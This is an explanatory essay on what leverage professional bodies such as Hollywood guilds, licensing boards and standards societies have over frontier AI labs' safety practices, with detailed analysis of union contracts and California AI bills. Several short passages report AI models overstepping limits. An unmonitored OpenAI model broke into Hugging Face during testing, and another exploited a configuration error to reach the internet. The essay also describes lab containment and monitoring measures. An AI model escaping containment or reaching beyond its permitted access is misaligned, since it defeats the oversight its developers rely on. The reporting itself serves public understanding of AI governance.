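# What leverage established professional bodies have over frontier AI development

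## Professional bodies, their powers, and the safety practices in question

A professional body is a standing organisation that represents, licenses, disciplines or sets standards for the members of an occupation, such as doctors, lawyers, actors, engineers or accountants. Since chatbots and image generators came into wide use in 2022 and 2023, many of these bodies have tried to influence how companies build and sell AI. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their decisions about testing, security and release affect risks well beyond any one occupation, such as AI systems helping people make biological weapons or escaping their developers' control. A professional body's leverage over those decisions depends on its legal powers, which vary considerably, and on which of a lab's activities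 it is trying to change.

### Five kinds of body

A union bargains with employers on behalf of workers. Once most employees in an American workplace have chosen a union, federal labour law requires the employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, though not to agree to anything. Any agreement the two sides sign is an enforceable contract. For example, if a nurses' union wins a cap on consecutive night shifts, an arbitrator can order a hospital that breaks the cap to pay the nurses. The contract binds the hospital but not the company that makes its scanners, even if the scanners greatly affect the nurses' work.

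Voluntary associations have power only over people who choose to join, and their heaviest penalty is expulsion. If the American Institute of Architects expels an architect for an ethical breach, the architect may no longer put "AIA" after their name, but keeps their state licence and can go on designing buildings. Antitrust law also restricts associations of independent professionals more than it restricts unions. It exempts employees who bargain together, but self-employed people who jointly fix their prices or agree to boycott a buyer risk a lawsuit for restraint of trade. Being called a "guild" doesn't determine which rule applies, since the Writers Guild of America is a union but the Authors Guild is not.

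A licensing board is a state authority, usually staffed by members of the profession, that decides who may practise. It can suspend or revoke a licence, and it can pursue unlicensed people for doing work that the law reserves to licence holders. North Carolina's dental board once sent letters to unlicensed teeth-whitening businesses ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission objected, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practising dentists has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. So a board can act against a company that has never held a licence, but only over reserved work, and it takes a legal risk if it seems to be protecting its own trade.

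Engineering societies write consensus standards, which are technical documents that a committee agrees on under published procedures. These standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court gives them force. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after a run of deadly explosions. Government inspectors can shut down a boiler where legislators have written the code into law, but the society itself cannot.

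Accountancy institutes write and enforce the rules for assurance, which is an independent practitioner's formal opinion on whether a company's claim is sound. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, also does this. These bodies have power over the auditor, who must stay independent of the client, gather enough evidence and withhold a clean opinion if the evidence falls short. Listed companies undergo audits because securities law requires them to file audited accounts. Where no law requires an audit, a lender or a large customer may insist on one.

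Contract, licensing and discipline, standards, and assurance are therefore each available only to a particular kind of body. Any professional body can use litigation, lobbying and public pressure. Litigation requires an injury that a court will recognise, and the court can then order payment or forbid conduct. A body without power over a company can lobby legislators to use theirs. Public pressure cannot compel a company, but one that wants to keep its customers, recruits and investors may give way to it.

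### Frontier labs and what they do about severe risks

Training an AI model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI have no fixed size, because whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Here, frontier safety practices are what a lab does to prevent harm on that scale.

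Much of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a short list of these, and the company grades models against thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which staff set to give warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google's testers also try to give a model the extra tools and computing power that a determined user would give it, because testing without them would understate what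 the model can do.

In plans from 2024 that remain on its website, Anthropic (2026) proposed to protect its model weights by granting staff only temporary access, each time with a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval, and by planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Labs must also contain the model itself. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, has teams of them try to break out of their isolated computing environments, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The company adopted much of this after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models, which nobody was monitoring, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging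 Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring checks every fragment of text a model processes and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill.

Another safety practice is holding a model back. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after monitors caught one exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four external research organisations would examine the company's models and monitoring from the inside.

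Labs publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with a framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the longest-running. Its version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to the list Anthropic (2026) keeps.

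Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. It names four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage their developer's work. The last covers systems that automate research itself, and it is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. For each threshold, the company lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

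Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusion. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

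An outside review can raise concerns about a company's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement for anything it did with the models.

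Anthropic can change its policy without outside permission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that with narrower commitments, such as delaying a highly capable model when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. However, Anthropic suggests in the policy that standards organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments on a voluntary basis until governments do. It concedes that for outside review of its own reports "there are no well-established organizations or procedures".

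### Data, products and frontier safety

A professional body's influence on a lab may affect one of three different areas. Data and labour terms determine whose work a lab may train on, what it pays for that work, and how employers may use AI on the job. Product safeguards are limits on what a released model will produce for users, such as a refusal to imitate a named actor's voice. Frontier safety practices are the tests, security measures, monitoring, release decisions and incident reports described above.

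There are reasons to doubt that a professional body strong enough to win payment for training data today could win a say over safety tests later. A dispute over data can be settled with money. A lab can pay for every book in its training set and then train exactly the same model, with the same dangerous capabilities and the same security around its weights. Product safeguards apply only once a user has the model, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, where refusing to imitate an actor would have made no difference.

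Professional bodies also have less bargaining power over safety practices than over the use of their members' work. Writers, actors and doctors can withhold work, likenesses or endorsements that a lab wants, but they have no similar control over the security of model weights. American labour law requires employers to bargain over wages and working conditions but generally lets them decline to bargain over what they make and when they release it. Lawsuits over safety face a similar obstacle, because an author whose book a lab has copied can point to an injury, while someone who fears a future catastrophe usually cannot.

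Competition adds another difficulty. A licensing deal with one lab pays the body's members regardless of what other labs do. But Google warns that some safety measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic gives the same reason for refusing to bind itself to its industry-wide recommendations. A body that asks one lab for more expensive safety work is therefore asking it to bear an expense that its rivals may avoid, and using a fifth more computing would be a large one.

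Finally, outsiders can often see for themselves whether a product safeguard works. For example, an actor can ask a chatbot for an imitation and listen to the result, though they cannot check who has access to the model's weights.

The boundary between product limits and frontier safety is not exact. Anthropic counts the filters that stop users getting help with biological weapons among its protections against catastrophe, although they are limits on a released product. They belong with frontier safety because of the severity of the harm they guard against. Progress in one area may also help the other. A lab that builds a reliable filter for one purpose can adapt it for another, and a union that has won a contract may have more money and standing when it lobbies. Such effects are worth looking for in each case but should not be assumed.

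### Four questions

A professional body's rules for its members bind only those members, and a contract binds only those who sign it. An AI lab may be neither a member nor a signatory. It may instead be a supplier to an employer who signed the contract, or employ a member who is free to leave the association.

An account of a professional body's power has to name the specific practice that power affects, such as a test, a release date or a payment. "AI safety" is too broad, since people use the phrase for problems ranging from rude chatbots to human extinction.

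Courts, arbitrators, licensing boards and government inspectors can impose consequences on a company that doesn't want to comply with a safety practice. A lab that enforces its own safety commitment can also amend it, as Anthropic's policy shows.

*What evidence shows that behaviour changed because of it?* This is the hardest question to answer, because labs change their practices often and for many reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its framework and made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. Constantin traces the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and to tests suggesting that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. If an engineering society had called for continuous monitoring that June, the timing alone could have made it look like the cause. Companies sometimes name an outside cause themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026)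 published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements, including California's SB 53. Such statements are useful but incomplete evidence, because a company may not want to admit that it was forced to change, and showing that existing practices line up with a law does not show that the law changed them. Better evidence would be a court order, internal documents that surface in a lawsuit, or a change at the lab subject to the requirement but at none of its competitors.

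An invented example shows how the questions apply together. Suppose a Guild of Court Interpreters, a voluntary association, signs an agreement with a frontier lab. The lab agrees to pay for recordings of members' work, to have its chatbot warn users that its translations are not certified for use in court, and to "consult the guild on safety". Six months later, the lab postpones a new voice model for extra tests of whether the model could run large-scale fraud, and the guild claims credit in its newsletter.

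The agreement binds the lab, which most members' codes could not do. Through it the guild won payment, which concerns data terms, and a warning label, which is a product safeguard. The guild can sue over either, and anyone can open the chatbot to check for the warning. The consultation clause might apply to frontier safety, but it specifies no test or decision, so a court could enforce little beyond the requirement to meet. The guild's claim to have delayed the model fails because the lab attributed the delay to a worrying result in its routine testing, and two competitors that never dealt with the guild postponed similar models in the same month.

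The consultation clause could instead commit the lab not to release any voice model until an outside tester, chosen with the guild's help, has reported on the risk of fraud. An arbitrator could block a release that broke this promise. If the tester's report was bad, and the lab's records showed that managers moved the launch date the next day and gave the clause as their reason, an association of interpreters would have changed a frontier safety practice.

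## Hollywood's guilds: contracts with studios and an arrangement with OpenAI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and in 2026 both agreed to new four-year contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the Hollywood studios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not parties to either contract. In October 2025, however, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI issued a joint statement about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, which had produced imitations of an actor without his permission.

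### How a guild contract binds a studio

The memorandum of agreement from the WGA (2026) ends with a long list of the companies the alliance represented in bargaining. Studios often set up a separate company to make a single film or series, so the list includes names like 12:05 AM Productions. Each company on the list must follow the agreement whenever it hires a writer for covered work. It can pay a writer more than the contract minimum, but a writer who agrees to take less can still claim the minimum. If the guild thinks a company has broken a term, it can take the dispute to an arbitrator from a panel the two sides chose in advance. A 1947 federal statute allows courts to enforce the arbitrator's award.

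Amazon Studios and Apple Development are on the list, and their parent companies also develop AI. The contract binds those two subsidiaries as employers of writers, but it does not affect how engineers elsewhere in Amazon train or test a language model.

Without special treatment in law, such a contract would look like a cartel, because thousands of people agree on a minimum price for their work and refuse to work for anyone who pays less. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits combinations in restraint of trade, and in 1908 the US Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott of a Connecticut manufacturer. Congress responded in the Clayton Act of 1914 by declaring that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce". In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Court held that a union is immune from antitrust law as long as it acts in its own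 interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

But a union's contract with employers is itself a combination with a group outside labour. The courts therefore recognised a second, non-statutory exemption for agreements that unions and employers reach by bargaining over wages, hours and working conditions. Congress had required employers to bargain, so it would make little sense to punish them for the resulting agreements.

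Both exemptions depend on the members being workers, not small businesses. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to treat a Pacific fishermen's union as a party to a labour dispute, because its members ran their own boats and were arguing about the price of fish. Three years later, a federal appeals court in New York took a similar view of the Dramatists Guild. Playwrights keep the copyright in their plays and license them to producers, so the minimum royalties the guild had negotiated were not wages. Novelists are in the same position. If a thousand of them agreed not to license a book to an AI lab for less than $5,000, the lab could sue them for price fixing, although each could lawfully refuse a lower offer alone.

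Screenwriters give up their copyright in exchange for their exemption. They usually write as employees, so the studio owns the script. Actors are in a similar position, and SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) told members that the employer legally owns everything it creates from their work on a film. A novelist can sue a lab for copying a book, but when an AI company copies scripts or films for training, usually only the studio can sue. The WGA must therefore usually persuade a studio to act. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guild wrote to the heads of seven studio groups in December 2024, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work.

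### The writers' terms

The 2023 writers' strike lasted nearly five months and ended with a new article on generative AI in the writers' contract. The article mostly protects pay and credit. Studios pay less for rewriting a screenplay than for writing one, so a studio might otherwise generate a draft with ChatGPT, hand it to a writer and offer only the rewriting fee. Under the WGA memorandum (2023), the machine's draft does not count as an earlier writer's work. The writer must receive at least the minimum fee for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for starting with no assigned material, and the draft cannot reduce the writer's credit.

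The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from generative AI. It cannot require them to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it can require them to use software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use generative AI needs the studio's consent.

The two sides did not settle whether anyone may train AI on scripts. The 2023 article reserves each side's legal position. Some television writers keep certain rights in their scripts, and they or the guild may still argue that training an AI on a script infringes those rights. The guild also won the right to meet with each company at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use AI.

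For 2026 the guild wanted a payment system for scripts that studios license to AI companies, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. Some websites reported that the new contract bans studios from licensing scripts for AI training, but TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* says a studio planning such a licence must meet the guild, which could then negotiate payment.

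The memorandum contains no ban, and it imposes a slightly weaker duty than TheWrap's account suggests. A company must give the guild written notice if it "grants a license" to train a commercial AI system on covered scripts. If the guild then asks for a meeting, the company must discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The company does not have to notify the guild before signing, reach an agreement with the guild or pay writers, and the guild cannot veto the licence.

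The definition of a licence leaves further gaps. The duty applies only if the studio receives compensation, the AI developer is outside its corporate group, and the developer is training a system that it will sell to the public. If Amazon Studios handed scripts to Amazon's own AI developers, this clause would not require it to tell the guild. Nor would a studio have to tell the guild if it commissioned a private model for its own staff. The guild keeps its general right under labour law to request information it needs to enforce the contract, and might uncover some of these cases that way. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that the clause makes licensing "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems fair.

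People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the studios would not fix a price for AI licences because none of them was about to grant one. The guild's more urgent problem was its health fund, which had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years. The WGA expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In return, the studios got a contract that runs until May 2030. Unless both sides agree to reopen it, the guild cannot bargain for a stronger AI clause before then.

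### Digital replicas and synthetic actors

Actors face a more direct form of replacement, since a studio can copy their faces and voices. In December 2023, 78% of voting SAG-AFTRA members approved their first contract with detailed terms on such copies (DLA Piper, 2023). The contract distinguishes two kinds. A studio makes an "employment-based digital replica" through an actor's work on a production, typically by scanning the actor on set. An "independently created digital replica" comes from another source, such as an earlier copy made for the actor. Studios need consent to use either kind. They must usually make further payments for the first, but the 2023 contract left the fee for the second to individual negotiation.

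The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the union tightened these terms. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary film footage without a scan, and the new contract gives those replicas the same protection as scanned ones. The 2023 contract let studios digitally alter a performance without new consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". Now only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts, so a producer cannot rewrite it afterwards to fit the alteration. From July 2027, studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. Anyone who uses an independently created replica must pay at least the union's daily rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings) wherever a live performance would earn them.

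The union also protected its ability to strike. During a strike, studios may not use an actor's replica for work that requires consent and that the actor could refuse to do in person. Otherwise, a studio might keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

Another part of the contract covers "synthetics", AI-generated performers that resemble no particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, whose debut alarmed many actors. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, observers expected the union to propose a "Tilly tax", under which a studio using a synthetic would pay a compensation fund whatever a human actor would have earned. The studios would not accept it, partly because they had no plans to use synthetics and disliked writing rules for a hypothetical practice.

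The two sides agreed on a procedure instead. A studio that wants a synthetic for a role a human could play must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film. It must add that value over a replica of a real actor as well as over the actor in person, so the danger of a stunt may not be enough to justify a synthetic. If the studio breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages beyond the actor's lost pay.

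The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty helps actors because studios cannot predict what an arbitrator will decide. He also expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. RedShark News reports that some people in the union were unconvinced by the standard, although 91.4% of the final vote was for the contract, according to Screen Daily. The threat of large damages should discourage casual use of synthetics, but the clause will protect few jobs if arbitrators accept modest artistic reasons as significant value.

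Two of the 2026 terms could affect AI companies indirectly. One requires studios to notify the union of AI training licences, and closely follows the writers' clause. The other makes a studio that transfers a replica responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the contract's replica terms in writing, including arbitration. If a lab bought a replica and the studio wanted to be free of that responsibility, the lab would have to accept arbitration, but only over its use of the actor's face and voice. The contract also requires studios to restrict access to replicas and take reasonable steps against theft. Labs protect their model weights in similar ways, but the contract does not cover weights.

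### Sora 2 and the joint statement

OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, at first by invitation. Users could type a description to get a realistic video with sound, then share it in an app. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) describes how users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech and of Michael Jackson stealing chicken nuggets. Users also made videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his permission, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA.

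By then OpenAI was hearing complaints from much of Hollywood. Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had issued public warnings. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association, protested that videos copying its members' films and characters were spreading across the service and social media. King's estate objected to disrespectful videos, and OpenAI agreed to remove them.

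On October 20, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA, Cranston, the two agencies and the Association of Talent Agents published a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" of Cranston and said it had strengthened its guardrails. Performers and everyone else would have the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

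According to the statement, this opt-in rule for voices and likenesses had applied from the start, but OpenAI's filters had failed to enforce it. If so, the union obtained better enforcement of an existing policy and a promise about complaints, although press reports presented the rule as a concession to Hollywood. OpenAI responded to the studios' copyright complaint with a separate promise to block well-known characters from the app's public feed.

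The statement left most practical questions open. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed in the filters or how often they still failed. It set no deadline for answering complaints and offered no compensation to performers whose likenesses got through the filters. SAG-AFTRA gained no right to inspect the system, and there was no arbitrator to hear disputes. OpenAI did not promise to keep the policy for any length of time or to apply it to later products.

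The parties also did not provide for a test of whether the new safeguards worked. An actor could check whether Sora refused a request containing their own name, but users who want a forbidden video will misspell the name or describe the face instead. A useful test would run hundreds of such requests before and after the change and count the failures. The statement did not commit OpenAI to running such a test or publishing the results.

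Outside pressure probably made OpenAI act sooner. The company signed an account of events that begins with Cranston's complaint to the union, and AP (2026) later attributed its crackdown on videos of public figures to an outcry from families' estates and an actors' union. The union's own contribution is much harder to isolate because the agencies, studios and estates were all complaining in the same few weeks.

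The safeguards lasted only until OpenAI closed Sora, a decision it announced on March 24, 2026, five months after the statement. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing resources to a new model for coding and business products, and did not want to pay to train another video model. These reasons are commercial, so the closure is poor evidence of union influence.

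Sora's closure did affect the guilds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to license Mickey Mouse and other characters for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. That deal collapsed with the app, eleven days before the date on the writers' new memorandum. The writers had been asking for a share of the money from AI licences, and Disney's was the most prominent example. TheWrap's sources said that its end played a part in the talks.

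The signatories of the joint statement also backed a more lasting remedy, the NO FAKES Act, which senators had introduced in 2024 and again in 2025 and which was then pending in the US Congress. The bill would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could sue those who knowingly make or publish unauthorised replicas, and online services would have to remove them after a complaint. OpenAI would have had to do this for videos in Sora's public feed.

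The 2025 bill is easier on companies that make the tools, which would be liable mainly for products designed or marketed to imitate particular people without permission. A general video generator probably would not count as one, which may be one reason OpenAI was comfortable supporting the bill. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, welcomed the company's policy but wanted protections "enshrined in law", understandably, since OpenAI could have reversed the policy at any time. Even if the bill passed, it would regulate replicas, and a lab could comply fully without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

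### Could a guild win a term on dangerous-capability testing?

SAG-AFTRA could take Disney to arbitration under its contract if Disney put a replica of Cranston in a film without his consent, but the union had no contract with OpenAI to enforce when users made videos of him with Sora. Cranston might have been able to sue under California law, which protects people against commercial use of their likeness, but the union's most effective remedy was to embarrass OpenAI publicly. An agreement with a lab about dangerous capabilities would need someone with the power to enforce it.

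The WGA could try to influence AI companies through the studios, which are their customers. For example, it could demand that studios buy AI tools only from labs that let outside experts test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The studios could refuse to discuss this demand because it has little to do with writers' wages or working conditions. Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a union may not hold up an entire contract over such a demand, so the guild could not lawfully strike for it.

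Even if a studio were sympathetic, a contract clause meant to change how OpenAI tests for biological weapons would probably be illegal. Since 1959, federal law has prohibited most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will not do business with another company. The courts make an exception for clauses that preserve the members' own work, which helps explain why a union can bargain over synthetic actors. A clause about weapons testing would not serve that purpose. Such a clause could also cost the guild its antitrust protection, which is weakest when a union and an employer agree to shut a third company out of a market.

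The other route is a direct contract with a lab. SAG-AFTRA has signed one with Ethovox, a much smaller AI developer that voice actors own and manage. In October 2024, Ethovox accepted the union's AI terms for a general-purpose voice model it was building. SAG-AFTRA told members that those who chose to license their voices to the company would have protection and fair pay. Ethovox needed recordings of professional voices, and the union could help supply them.

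A frontier lab could sign a similar agreement and add a promise about outside testing, like the one in the hypothetical interpreters' contract. The parties would need to think about the remedy for breaking that promise, because an actor loses no wages when a chatbot gives someone instructions for growing a pathogen. The contract would have to set a penalty in advance unless the arbitrator could delay the model's release.

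This route also carries some legal risk. Actors who license their voices to a lab without working for it look more like novelists selling rights than like employees. If they set their terms together, the lab might argue that the labour exemption does not cover them.

The larger obstacle is that the guilds have little that a frontier lab wants beyond their members' voices and likenesses. The studios own the scripts and films, and a strike would stop film production but not model training. Neither guild represents the people who train the models, and any union of lab employees would have to be organized separately.

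OpenAI's treatment of Sora suggests that a lab might give up little for Hollywood's cooperation. When computing power was short, the company abandoned video generation and a $1 billion partnership with Disney, and put the resources into coding and business products. A company willing to do that is unlikely to give an actors' union a say over the release of its most important models.

The guilds would also have to persuade their own members. In 2026 the writers' most pressing concern was a health fund running out of money. To win a concession on biological weapons, a guild might have to give up one on pay or health insurance, which members elect its leaders to improve. A union can make such a trade, but it would be asking screenwriters to give up gains of their own for a benefit that goes to everyone.

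A joint statement would be much easier to get. OpenAI already publishes voluntary safety commitments and would give up little by repeating one alongside a guild. Public embarrassment worked in October 2025, but it would be harder to create over a skipped safety test, because the test's absence produces nothing the public can watch.

The WGA has so far not tried to bargain over these risks. Its published list of AI policy work since 2023 is mainly about copyright, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. SAG-AFTRA has gone further, but by lobbying rather than bargaining. In 2024 it wrote to California's governor in support of the frontier safety bill SB 1047.

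## Lobbying for frontier safety laws: the actors' union and California's bills

A law can reach further than a union contract because it binds every company it covers, including those that have signed nothing, so no lab has to pay for a safety measure that its rivals can skip. Laws can also cover subjects unrelated to actors' wages, such as biological weapons. In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a bill of this kind, SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the union had never before supported an AI bill outside its own industry.

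### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill for models that did not yet exist. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. In its analysis of the June 2024 version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the day had used.

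Under that version, a developer could not have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or $500 million in damage. From 2028 the developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor. Companies that rent out the computing clusters used for training would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut the machines down in an emergency.

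Legislators amended the bill over the summer, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. The version that reached Newsom let developers choose their own safeguards. Each developer would have had to give the attorney general its safety plan, and could have faced liability if a model under its control caused harm or put the public in imminent danger. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

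### The actors' case for the bill

SAG-AFTRA was not among the bill's registered supporters while legislators were working out these terms. In June the committee listed nearly 40 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies. The only union was the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom on September 9, after both houses had passed the bill. The governor could sign or veto it but not rewrite it, so the union was too late to affect its terms, whereas Anthropic had complained earlier and won amendments.

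The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) quotes from the union's letter. The union accurately described the bill's purpose, which was to make developers test for and guard against disasters such as biological attacks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But as evidence of the danger, it cited deepfake pornography of its own members and the theft of their likenesses.

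SB 1047 would have done almost nothing for those members. A fake video can do an actor lasting harm, but it does not cause the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that the bill was meant to prevent. People can also make one with software far too small to meet the bill's computing threshold.

The actors' experience still has some bearing on the bill, because they had watched people do harm with a new technology before the law caught up. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, told The Verge that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". Their experience is a reason to legislate before a catastrophe, but it doesn't help answer the questions that divided experts, such as whether computing power is a good measure of danger. A governor who doubted that it was could sympathise with the actors and still veto the bill.

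The union may also have had tactical reasons. Two women's groups wrote to Newsom at about the same time, and The Verge suggests that all three saw strategic value in joining the coalition, although the bill was not designed to address their main concerns. An ally on SB 1047 might, in return, support a bill about digital replicas.

On September 24, more than 125 Hollywood figures published an open letter with a different argument. *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, a Los Angeles Times story carried by Government Technology, reports that they thanked Newsom for signing two bills to protect artists and said this one was "about protecting everyone". They cited a statement by more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who believed that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. This evidence supports the bill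 much better than deepfakes do, because it came from people who had worked on these systems.

The signatories were borrowing that expertise, but they also used their own fame and political support. "We voted for you," they reminded Newsom. J.J. Abrams, who signed, had donated $32,400 to the governor's 2022 campaign. Fran Drescher, then SAG-AFTRA's president, also signed, as did Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of the national board. Sean Astin, then one of those board members, also sent Newsom his own letter, arguing that no other bill would regulate "the largest of the large language models". Astin was addressing what SB 1047 did, which the union had mostly left out of its letter.

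### The veto and the bill the union won

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

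He did not mention the actors. About a week earlier, he had told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Personal lobbying may therefore have mattered, but Hollywood's was not enough to persuade him.

The union had much more success with AB 2602, a bill on digital replicas that Newsom signed at the union's Los Angeles headquarters 12 days before the veto. Some contracts had given a studio the use of a performer's voice and likeness forever. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), the new law makes a clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering replicas. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable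 if the performer had either one. The law also protects performers outside the union, which the 2023 strike settlement could not do.

There is good evidence that SAG-AFTRA made a difference to AB 2602, which it sponsored. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* reports that the union helped draft the bill and counted it among its top legislative priorities. The bill's author thanked the union and the state labour federation for their partnership, according to the Office of Assemblymember Kalra (2024). SAG-AFTRA gave some of the credit to its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, for lobbying the governor's office.

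The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had opposed AB 2602 unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adopted many of the changes the association wanted. OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024) reports that the association no longer opposed the bill by late August, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 1. Newsom could therefore sign AB 2602 without angering a major industry, but he could not do so with SB 1047.

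AB 2602 can apply to a frontier lab, but only as an employer or client. If OpenAI hired an actor to record a voice for ChatGPT, the law would limit what the contract could say about a replica of that voice. It would not affect how OpenAI tests the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

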